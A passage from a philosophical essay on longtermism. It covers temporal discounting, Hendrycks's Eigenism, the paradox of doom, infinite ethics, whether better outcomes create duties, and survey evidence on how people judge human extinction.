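Parfit's second objection limits the discount much more. Kinship gives our relatives extra weight. As kinship fades, that extra weight disappears but what we owe to everyone remains, so a distant descendant should never count for less than a stranger alive today. A constant discount rate eventually breaks this rule. At 1.5%, one of us would count for as much as 1,710 descendants 500 years from now. We could accept that only if we would also put one of our own ahead of 1,710 living strangers, which Mogensen thinks would require too much "clan loyalty".

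So the discount rate has to fall towards zero, and later generations may then reverse plans we made for them, even if they learn nothing new. Many economists think such reversals are irrational. Mogensen replies that a society consists of different people at different times, and that it isn't irrational for new people with their own children to care about to have different priorities.

Kinship also seems too personal to justify a discount rate for the whole world. If you live in a rich country, poor people abroad and their great-grandchildren may be equally unrelated to you, so kinship gives you no reason to put today's poor first. Mogensen therefore considers what humanity as a whole has reason to do. He imagines that one woman's son, another woman's daughter, and a stranger to both women are drowning. The women can save two of the three, but only by working together. Neither woman has a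 reason of her own to prefer the other's child to the stranger, but together they have most reason to save their two children. Everyone alive today might likewise have a shared reason to put the next generation first.

Mogensen still finds a limit on discounting from this perspective, although there are no living strangers to compare our descendants with. Their absence is only an accident, so he suggests asking how we would treat humans we discovered on another planet. Leaving extinction risk aside, he concludes that later welfare should probably never count for less than 1/500 of our own.

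This discount is modest compared with the numbers in longtermist estimates. If we gave every life in the restricted estimate a weight of 1/500, spending $100 on AI safety would still do as much good as saving 0.2 present lives, which is eight times as much good as spending it on the nets. Mogensen also thinks that much of our partiality is permitted rather than required. For example, parents may buy their child an expensive present, but they may also buy a cheaper one and give the difference to charity.

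Another reason some economists want a positive δ is that impartiality seems to require too much sacrifice. Kenneth Arrow calculated in 1996 that, without pure time preference, the present generation should save at least two-thirds of its income. Discounting for kinship doesn't solve this problem, because a weight of 1/500 would still require enormous sacrifices if there are enough future people. Parfit thought that we should instead limit the sacrifices that morality can require. His solution is better, because a constant discount rate would also let us ignore a terrible disaster in the distant future that we could prevent with almost no sacrifice.

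### Weakening connection

A related argument starts from people's concern for their own futures. A 20-year-old may care less about what happens to her at 80, when she will have few of her current plans and memories. Ahmed (2018), in *Rationality and Future Discounting*, thinks the best justification for discounting your own future is roughly that less of you will be around to have it. But he argues that the standard version of this argument supports only a kind of discounting that leaves you open to exploitation.

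Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, extends the idea of weakening connection to other people. Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, mainly wants to work out what an AI should care about when it can be copied or merged, but he applies the same theory to humans. Each agent has an identity made up of things such as memories, values and relationships, and other beings carry parts of it to different degrees. The agent should maximise

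S = c₁w₁ + c₂w₂ + c₃w₃ + …

where w is the welfare of each being and c, between 0 and 1, is how much of the agent's identity that being carries. A complete egoist gives herself a c of 1 and everyone else 0. A utilitarian gives everybody 1. Hendrycks recommends something in between, with high values for family and friends and low ones for strangers.

Hendrycks argues that this makes a separate discount rate unnecessary. Information degrades as people pass it on, so our connection to later generations weakens by itself. In his view, we should care a great deal about our grandchildren's world, but people a million years from now may have almost nothing in common with us. He therefore objects to an early draft of Greaves and MacAskill's paper, which treated effects within the first century as little more than tie-breakers.

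The theorem he cites, the data processing inequality, doesn't establish this. It proves that passing information along a chain can't increase what it reveals about the original, but not that any information must be lost. We can copy a digital file perfectly for as long as we maintain the copies. On this theory, a civilisation that froze our values and preserved our culture exactly could keep its full weight for a million years, while descendants who outgrew our mistakes would count for less and less. Connection is also a poor proxy for time, since your great-granddaughter may carry more of your identity than a stranger alive today.

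Hendrycks's preferred measure of connection also divides the credit for each piece of information among everyone who carries it, which damages longtermism more than any discount. Suppose that a common language and culture make up a tenth of your identity. If a billion people share them, each gets a c of one ten-billionth from this source, for a total of 0.1. If 10¹⁴ people share them, the total is still 0.1. Additional people who are no more distinctive add nothing to the total, however happy they are.

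But the same is true of their suffering. If all of them were in agony, having 10¹⁴ of them would be no worse than having a billion. This is very hard to accept, and Hendrycks says a better measure may exist. His theory also does not justify reckless AI development, which he condemns because extinction would destroy everything that people now share.

### The Paradox of Doom

Setting pure time preference aside leaves the other part of δ, the risk of extinction. Growiec and Prettner examine how this risk affects people's willingness to invest in the future. In their model, humanity has a chance M of dying out in each period, and as long as it survives, each individual has a chance m of dying. For someone who cares only about herself, the weight of the next period is

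(1 − M) × (1 − m)

If M is 0.1% a year and m is 2%, she discounts the future by about 2.1% a year, and it makes no difference to her whether she dies alone or with everyone else. Someone who cares as much about her descendants as about herself can regard them as a kind of insurance against her own death. When the population is steady, new people replace those who die, so the weight of the next period is 1 − M and her discount rate falls to 0.1%. She can't insure against extinction, because it would kill her descendants too.

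People who come to believe that extinction is more likely discount the future more, so they have less reason to invest in anything that pays off slowly, including measures against extinction. Growiec and Prettner call this the paradox of doom. The chance that anyone will be alive to benefit from a project that takes a century to pay off is 90% if the risk of extinction is 0.1% a year, but only 37% if it is 1%. Likewise, permanently halving a yearly risk of 0.1% adds 1,000 years to humanity's expected future, while halving a risk of 1% adds only 100.

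Growiec and Prettner allow one exception, which is that people may still support a measure if they are convinced it will lower the risk. This exception is much broader than it sounds, because the purpose of prevention is to lower the risk. A woman who learns that she is seriously ill has less reason to pay into her pension but plenty of reason to see a doctor. The paradox better explains why a frightened society might neglect its schools and forests than why it would neglect AI safety.

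The paradox also depends on the danger continuing, so it has little force if we are living in a temporary "time of perils". If we don't know how dangerous later centuries will be, we should average the weights that the possible rates give to future welfare, rather than the rates themselves. Suppose the yearly risk is equally likely to be 1% or 0.1%. Discounting at the average rate of 0.55% would give welfare in 1,000 years less than half a per cent of the weight of present welfare. The average of the two weights is about 18%, nearly all of it from the chance that the risk is low.

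Growiec and Prettner think governments now mostly act as if the risk of extinction were zero, which is no better. They propose international agreements, including coordination on AI safety, to make collective decisions more farsighted.

### Infinite futures

The most technical argument for discounting assumes that the future never ends. If there are infinitely many happy generations, their total welfare is infinite, and adding one more leaves it infinite. Without a discount, it seems nothing we do can increase the total.

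Two principles seem hard to reject even in this case. The first, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, is that a history is better if some generation is better off and none is worse off. The second, finite anonymity, is that swapping the welfare of two generations makes a history neither better nor worse. In 1960, Tjalling Koopmans showed that some plausible conditions on a formula for ranking endless histories imply a preference for earlier benefits. In 1965, Peter Diamond found that no ranking can satisfy both Pareto's principle and finite anonymity and also be continuous, which means, roughly, that tiny changes in every generation's welfare can't abruptly change a history's place in the ranking.

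Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved in 2003 that giving up continuity doesn't help if we want a formula that assigns every endless history a number. In their proof, each generation fares either well or badly. Each generation is labeled with a different fraction between 0 and 1, so that every fraction is used once. For any number x between 0 and 1, A(x) is the history in which only the generations with labels below x fare well, and B(x) is the same history with one more generation faring well.

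By the first principle, B(x) must score higher than A(x), so there is a gap between their scores. For any larger number y, infinitely many more generations fare well in A(y) than in A(x), so A(y) must also score higher than B(x), though showing this may require swapping two generations. The gap for y therefore lies entirely above the gap for x. Every number between 0 and 1 would need its own separate gap, which is impossible because each gap would contain a different fraction, and there are more numbers between 0 and 1 than there are fractions.

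A constant discount rate avoids the problem by giving up the second principle. If there is a limit on how well any generation can fare, the discounted total is finite, and we can compare any two histories. But the theorems show only that no formula can give us everything we wanted, not that later welfare matters less. We might prefer to do without a formula rather than discount later welfare.

Tarsney and Wilkinson (2023), in *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, which later became a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), take this approach. They compare histories by adding up the differences between them, location by location, where a location might be a person or a point in space and time. For example:

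| Location | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 and all later ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First history | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Second history | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Difference | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Both totals are infinite, but the differences add up to 1, so the first history is better. A similar rule works for uncertain outcomes. If our choice changes the probabilities at only finitely many locations, we can ignore the others and reason as if the world were finite.

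The universe may well be infinite, but we can influence only a finite part of it before it becomes too cold and empty for life. On some theories, random fluctuations would keep producing occasional minds forever after that, and our actions might affect which ones appear. Tarsney and Wilkinson point out that we have no way to predict these effects, so they don't favour one option over another.

More speculative possibilities make the value of survival hard to calculate. Our descendants might learn to create new universes or to run infinitely many computations, and preventing extinction would raise the chance that they do. If every resulting life were good, this would count strongly in favour of survival. But suppose that half of an infinite population has welfare 1 and the other half −1. Total welfare then depends on the order in which we add people up, and no order is obviously right.

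The same difficulty arises when we try to improve the values of an infinite civilisation. Suppose its members' welfare levels alternate between 2 and 6 under one set of values, and between 3 and 4 under another. The first gives the higher average, but infinitely many people do better under each set of values, and the differences have no definite sum. A rule that uses people's positions in space and time could rank the two, but the ranking would then depend on how the same people were arranged.

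Some gaps in the ranking seem unavoidable. Tarsney and Wilkinson report that no one can explicitly write down a complete ranking of infinite histories that satisfies finite anonymity and even a weak form of the first principle. They accept that some histories can't be ranked but hope that this won't affect too many real choices. If it did, they think we would have good reason to reject their version of the total view.

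Pure time preference wouldn't solve this problem, because the universe may also be infinite in space. To keep the total finite, we would also have to care less about people the further they live from Earth, which hardly anyone finds plausible. Other theories of value face similar problems. On his blog Hands and Cities, Carlsmith calls infinite ethics "everyone's problem" and guesses that the best response is to help civilisation become wise and capable enough to deal with it.

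Tarsney and Wilkinson think that when we can compare infinite outcomes, the possibility of infinite effects strengthens the case for longtermism, since almost all such effects lie in the far future. But this reasoning is extremely fanatical, because it implies that the slightest increase in the chance of an infinitely better future would outweigh saving everyone alive today.

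## Whether a better outcome creates a duty to bring it about

Even if longtermists are right that later lives count in full and that reducing the risk of an AI catastrophe does far more good than anything else we could do with the money, it doesn't follow that anyone has to do it. A passer-by may leave a football in a pond, even though fetching it would have the better outcome, but he may not leave a drowning child there. Greaves and MacAskill therefore have to show that protecting the far future is a duty, as saving the child is.

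### The argument from stakes

Their argument has two premises:

1. If the difference in value between our options is very large, choosing well breaks no serious constraint, and it costs us comparatively little, then we ought to choose an option that is close to the best.
2. The most important decisions people face today meet all three conditions.

It follows that in these decisions we ought to choose an option close to the best. If their claim about value is right, any such option is also close to the best for the far future, so we ought to do roughly what is best for the far future. What we ought to do here depends on the evidence we have, so a donor who funds promising research that comes to nothing has done nothing wrong. A constraint is a rule against treating people in certain ways, such as torturing them, even for a good end.

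The first premise is modest because it allows that some acts are always wrong and that others, such as saving your own child, are always permissible. Greaves and MacAskill support it with cases in which something ordinarily permissible becomes wrong. In wartime, for example, people may be obligated to give up luxuries, live apart from their families and risk their lives. But war mostly threatens existing people with terrible harm, so a critic can accept the example and still deny that the chance to create more happy people raises the stakes in the same way.

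Whether the stakes are high enough to create a duty depends on the size of the future. Greaves and MacAskill say the stakes are very high at least on their two larger estimates, both of which depend on small chances of space settlement or digital life. On their restricted estimate, AI safety still does 4,000 times as much good as mosquito nets. But if the risk of extinction stays at 20% every century, AI safety does only twice as much good, and a twofold difference doesn't usually make generosity a duty.

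Donating to AI safety research violates no serious constraint, but governments might face harder choices. Greaves and MacAskill ask whether the French Revolution's long-term benefits, if it had any, would justify the guillotine. They think not, because constraints this serious may hold whatever the stakes, and because there is nearly always another way to get most of the benefit. AI could produce exceptions to the second reason. A government convinced that a foreign laboratory was about to lose control of a superintelligence might see no alternative to bombing it with the staff inside. The argument from stakes does not support the bombing, since it applies only to actions that violate no serious constraint.

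The cost condition is easiest to meet when people have already decided how much to give away and only have to choose where. Wilkinson points out that the duty may therefore cover few decisions. If we ask how much to give in total, the argument might seem to require almost everything we have. Greaves and MacAskill reply that even if there is a limit to the sacrifice morality can demand, rich societies and most of their members are nowhere near it.

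This condition counts only what the agent gives up. Funding AI safety instead of bed nets costs a donor nothing extra, but some children the money would have saved will die of malaria. Greaves and MacAskill compare the donor to a Briton deciding whether to fight in the Second World War. He may have a duty to fight even though the expected benefit to any other individual is tiny. But the Briton, like a voter, isn't giving up a chance to save many identified people.

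### Whether an improvement has to benefit someone

Floris (2026) observes that the debate about longtermism has mostly assumed a consequentialist duty to do good, owed to nobody in particular. Many other philosophers think we owe help to the people who would benefit from it. Mogensen argues in *Staking Our Future* that, on such a view, we need not have a duty to make the future better. The reason, as Thornley summarises it, is that we could make the future far better without making it better for anyone (the non-identity problem).

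Mogensen illustrates this with Hiroko, who can have a mildly happy child or no child and would be equally well off either way. Few people think she has a duty to have the child. Greaves and MacAskill reply that this reasoning would also excuse governments from fighting climate change. Nearly all the expected damage from warming will fall on people who aren't yet born, and any serious climate policy will affect who those people are.

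That is an awkward result for Mogensen, but one could explain the duty to cut emissions differently. We are causing the warming, and our duties not to do harm are usually stricter than our duties to provide benefits. (Anyone who says this still has to explain how we can harm people who wouldn't otherwise have existed.)

A company that builds a superintelligence it can't control endangers everyone alive, and its duty not to do so doesn't depend on how large the future is. Longtermists need to appeal to the size of the future mainly to argue that donors, voters and others who could reduce a danger someone else is creating have a duty to do so.

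### One large complaint against many tiny ones

*Essays on Longtermism* (2025) contains three replies to the argument from stakes. In *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, Curran leaves the non-identity problem aside, grants that future people can have complaints just as living people can, and assumes that our choices don't affect how many people there will be. She objects that, even so, each future person's complaint is tiny.

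Curran argues from contractualism, the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's theory that an act is right if it follows a principle nobody could reasonably reject. People can object to a principle only because of how it affects them. We compare their objections one at a time instead of adding them up, so no number of headaches can outweigh one person's death.

Suppose that Maya, who is alive now, will certainly die without treatment and lose 50 years of life. For the same money, we could protect 10¹⁴ future people from a one-in-a-billion risk of dying equally early. In expectation, this would save

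10¹⁴ × 10⁻⁹ = 100,000 lives

But each future person would gain only a billionth of 50 years, or about 1.6 seconds. If we compare claims one at a time, Maya's is much stronger than any of theirs.

One might reply that some future people will actually die, and that each will lose as much as Maya. Curran accepts this if the risks are independent, because we could then be practically certain that about 100,000 people would die without our help, and contractualists allow us to save the greater number. But the catastrophes that worry longtermists tend to affect everyone or no one. In that case, there is a one-in-a-billion chance that all 10¹⁴ people die, and otherwise none do. The 100,000 deaths are only an average, and we still have to discount each person's complaint to a billionth of Maya's.

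Longtermists therefore have to defend adding up tiny claims. They can start by pointing out that it would be odd never to do so. Curran imagines a volcano with a 0.05% chance of erupting and killing all ten million people in a city. The government can either protect the city or save Donald, a patient elsewhere who will otherwise die. Most of us would want it to protect the city, which saves 5,000 lives in expectation. But each resident faces a risk of only one in 2,000, so contractualism seems to require saving Donald.

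Curran agrees that this is hard to accept and suggests two ways out. One is to judge a programme of disaster prevention as a whole, because a large enough programme will almost certainly save someone. But a programme with a 70% chance of saving lives also seems worth having, and this reply doesn't cover that case. The reply might also justify a useless project that belonged to a successful programme.

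Her other suggestion is more convincing. We know how to make buildings that withstand earthquakes, and the longer they stand, the more likely they are to save someone. She thinks efforts to prevent catastrophes in the far future are unlikely to succeed because we have so little control over what happens, and more time doesn't help.

AI safety doesn't fit neatly on either side, since its chance of success is low partly because a catastrophe is unlikely and partly because we know little about how to prevent one. The claims are also much larger than 1.6 seconds if we use Greaves and MacAskill's guesses about what $1 billion achieves. To compare these claims with those for nets, suppose that an early death takes away 50 years of life and that protecting one child costs $5. At $4,000 per life saved, that protection lowers each child's risk of death by one in 800.

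| Person with a claim | Cut in risk of death | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Maya | Certain death averted | 50 years |
| A child who gets a net | 1 in 800 | 23 days |
| Anyone threatened by AI, if the risk of catastrophe is 5% | 1 in 2,000 | 9 days |
| Anyone threatened by AI, if the risk is 0.1% | 1 in 100,000 | 4.4 hours |
| A future person in Maya's example | 1 in a billion | 1.6 seconds |

People alive now also have these claims to protection from AI risk, and the size of the claims depends on how much we spend in total. If a donor gives $10,000 and the risk is 0.1%, each person gains about 0.16 seconds of expected life, whereas a child given a bed net gains 23 days, however few nets the donor buys. A contractualist donor should therefore buy nets, but a government with a large budget has a harder choice.

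Some philosophers allow us to add up claims only when they are similar enough in strength to the claims on the other side. Curran argues in *Longtermism and aggregation* that longtermism also conflicts with this view. She is surely right about gains of 1.6 seconds, but nine days and 23 days look more comparable. If we may add such claims up, those of eight billion living people easily outweigh those of the 200 million children we could protect with the same $1 billion.

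### Whether doing enough is enough

In her chapter "Against a Moral Duty to Make the Future Go Best", Charlotte Unruh rejects the first premise. She thinks we have a duty to help others often enough, but are largely free to decide whom to help and when. Someone who gives generously to a local hospice may have done her duty, and needs no special excuse for not funding AI safety.

*In Defense of Stakes Sensitivity*, by Richard Yetter Chappell, replies with a thought experiment. Suppose a stranger is drowning, and your finger is resting on a button that will send a robot lifeguard. It would be indecent to refuse to press it on the grounds that you have committed to supporting music instead. Now add a second button that supports the arts, and suppose that only the first button you press will work. Some people would say that you may now choose the arts. But if the lifeguard button prevented a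 genocide instead of saving one stranger, choosing the arts would again be indecent.

These cases show that our freedom to choose whom to help shrinks as the stakes rise, but not that it disappears when we choose between real causes. Pressing the button is certain to prevent the genocide, while a donation to AI safety has a very small chance of preventing a catastrophe. Much of the donation's expected benefit may also consist of lives that would otherwise never begin. Unruh could accept Chappell's verdict about the genocide and still allow people to choose their own charities.

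Chappell also argues that we shouldn't care only about duty, because good people want to make the best choice they can when a lot is at stake, instead of asking how little they can get away with. Unruh had anticipated this argument, and finds it unclear what difference the size of the future makes if sacrifices for present and future generations both go beyond duty. Chappell answers that the size of the future can make one sacrifice more worthwhile than the other.

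This is good advice for someone who already wants to do as much good as possible. It doesn't give us grounds to blame anyone else, because we don't normally blame people for failing to do more than their duty.

### Caring about lives we can't imagine

In *Authenticity, Meaning and Alienation*, Riedener questions whether we should care as much about people in the distant future as about strangers alive today. He assumes that a good life consists at least partly of objective goods, such as friendship and achievement, and that life in a million years will be so different that we have little idea what these goods will be. For example, our descendants might sense magnetic fields and enjoy "schmusic", which performers make by moving magnets around the audience.

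His first argument concerns authenticity. In his example, Leah teaches Zen in Melbourne, but she finds meditation tedious, doubts that she understands the philosophy, and would much rather dance. Something seems wrong with a life organised around values she doesn't appreciate. Someone who works to benefit people a million years from now is worse placed than Leah, because she doesn't know what will make their lives good. She can want them to live well, but she can't care about the particular things that will involve.

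The other argument is about meaning. Egan donates sperm, and Djamila uses it to have a daughter, Imani, whom she raises with great care. Imani has a very good life. Even if Egan could have predicted this, Imani's happiness seems to add more meaning to Djamila's life than to his, because so much of what is good about Imani's life reflects Djamila's character and choices. At best, our relationship to someone a million years from now will be like Egan's to Imani.

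Riedener thinks people alive now should sometimes come first, however many future people are at stake. He doesn't express this priority as a discount, because enough future people would outweigh any fixed discount. He still wants us to do much more for the far future than we do now, but he objects to a life in which every choice depends on the far future and everything else matters only as a tie-breaker. Likewise, he thinks the United States should spend more on AI safety but should also help Ukraine, simply for the sake of the Ukrainians.

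Riedener is persuasive about how to live a whole life, but his reasons seem much weaker in an emergency. If a concert hall full of Schönberg's admirers is on fire, you have a strong reason to get them out even if you find his music unbearable. We also understand suffering better than schmusic. We may have no idea what our descendants will enjoy, but we can predict that they won't want to be in agony. Riedener's argument therefore barely weakens the case for preventing an AI regime that would cause vast misery.

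### Reasons to preserve humanity that don't depend on numbers

Riedener accepts that there may be reasons to care about humanity's future other than the number of people in it. He expects these reasons to be less overwhelming, since the huge numbers were what made the future seem so important.

Frick defends a reason of this kind in *On the Survival of Humanity* (2017). He holds that humanity is valuable in itself, and that the right response to that value is to sustain humanity rather than to create as many happy people as possible. This fits his view that we have no reason to create people merely because they would be happy. Similarly, someone who loves the Welsh language wants people to keep speaking it, but needn't want it to have as many speakers as possible. On this account, a stable population of a hundred million might preserve what matters as well as one of ten billion, and we would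 have no duty to fill the galaxy with people.

Whether conscious AI successors could preserve this value depends on what we value about humanity. If we value our particular species and its history, they couldn't, just as inventing a beautiful new language wouldn't save Welsh. If we value our capacity to reason, love one another and act morally, conscious machines with the same capacities might carry it on.

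In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), Samuel Scheffler asks how you would react to learning that you will live a normal lifespan but the Earth will be destroyed 30 days after your death. You would lose no years of life, yet many of your projects might seem pointless. A cancer researcher might see little reason to keep looking for a cure that would take decades to find. Scheffler also considers a world in which everyone has become infertile, so that humanity dies out without anyone dying early. He suspects that many people would lose interest even in activities that don't aim at future results, such as enjoying art.

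If Scheffler is right, we have reasons of our own to want people to live after us. But it isn't clear how far ahead these reasons extend. We know that the Sun will eventually make the Earth uninhabitable, and hardly anyone finds cancer research pointless because of that. His argument supports concern for the next several generations much better than concern for people in a million years.

Conscious AI could continue some of our projects but not others. A mathematician might be happy for a machine to finish her proof, but a cancer researcher wants to help beings who can get cancer. Someone who hopes to pass on a religious tradition would want successors who sincerely practised it. An AI that had taken power for its own purposes might not continue any of these projects, even if it was conscious and happy.

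In *The Precipice*, Ord draws on Edmund Burke's idea that society is a partnership between the living, the dead and people yet to be born. He argues that we have inherited farming, medicine and much else from about 100 billion people to whom we can never return the favour, so we should pass this inheritance on. He also thinks that extinction would end our chance to make up for past wrongs, such as damage to the environment and the persecution of whole peoples.

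One could object that we never asked for this inheritance, and that if there is no next generation, nobody misses out on it. Many of our ancestors did make sacrifices for people they would never meet. Their hopes are not worthless, but most of them were probably thinking of their grandchildren rather than a civilisation that lasts a million years.

Ord counts new kinds of moral agents as part of humanity, so conscious machines could be our heirs if we chose to hand the future over to them. A takeover would be different because we would not have made that choice. Machines might clean up the environment after we were gone, but it is less clear that they could apologise for slavery unless they belonged to the same continuing community as the people responsible for it.

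### How people judge extinction

Parfit thought extinction would be far worse than a war that kills almost everyone, and he expected most people to disagree. Schubert, Caviola and Faber tested his prediction in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019) with 2,507 participants, drawn from the British public, the American public and British students. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. They then said whether the difference was greater between the first two or the last two. Those who chose the last two count as judging extinction uniquely bad.

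In the main British study, the researchers randomly assigned participants to different versions of the question:

| Version | Approximate share who judged extinction uniquely bad |
|---|---|
| Standard question | 23% |
| The catastrophe kills zebras instead of humans | 44% |
| The catastrophe sterilises people instead of killing them | 47% |
| A reminder to consider the long-term consequences | 50% |
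| Humanity will have a very long and very good future if it survives | 77% |

Parfit's prediction was right for the standard question, although a catastrophe that kills 80% of people leaves many more survivors than his war did. The other results suggest that people normally focus on the immediate deaths and think little about the lost future. Opponents of longtermism therefore can't rely much on the 23%, since it more than doubles after a simple reminder. But longtermists can't claim that everyone agrees with them after reflection, because about half the participants who received the reminder still didn't judge extinction uniquely bad. The 77% also depends on telling participants that the future will be wonderful, which nobody can guarantee.

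These judgements are useful evidence about why extinction gets so little attention. They can't settle how bad extinction would be, because most people could be wrong about that. They also don't establish whether anyone has a duty to prevent it, since the participants compared outcomes and didn't say how much anyone should sacrifice.

Schubert, Caviola and Faber later did research with Julian Savulescu that Schubert summarises in Tremlett's *Summary thread* (2025). They asked Americans to choose between a charity for their compatriots and one for whoever needed help most in any country. The further in the future the beneficiaries lived, the more often participants chose the global charity. The effect was somewhat smaller, but still present, when the researchers told participants to assume that the United States would still exist. Participants' preference for their own families and local communities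 also weakened when the beneficiaries lived further in the future. So the special duties that people feel towards their own group seem to fade with distance in time, which leaves open how much they think they owe to future people in general.
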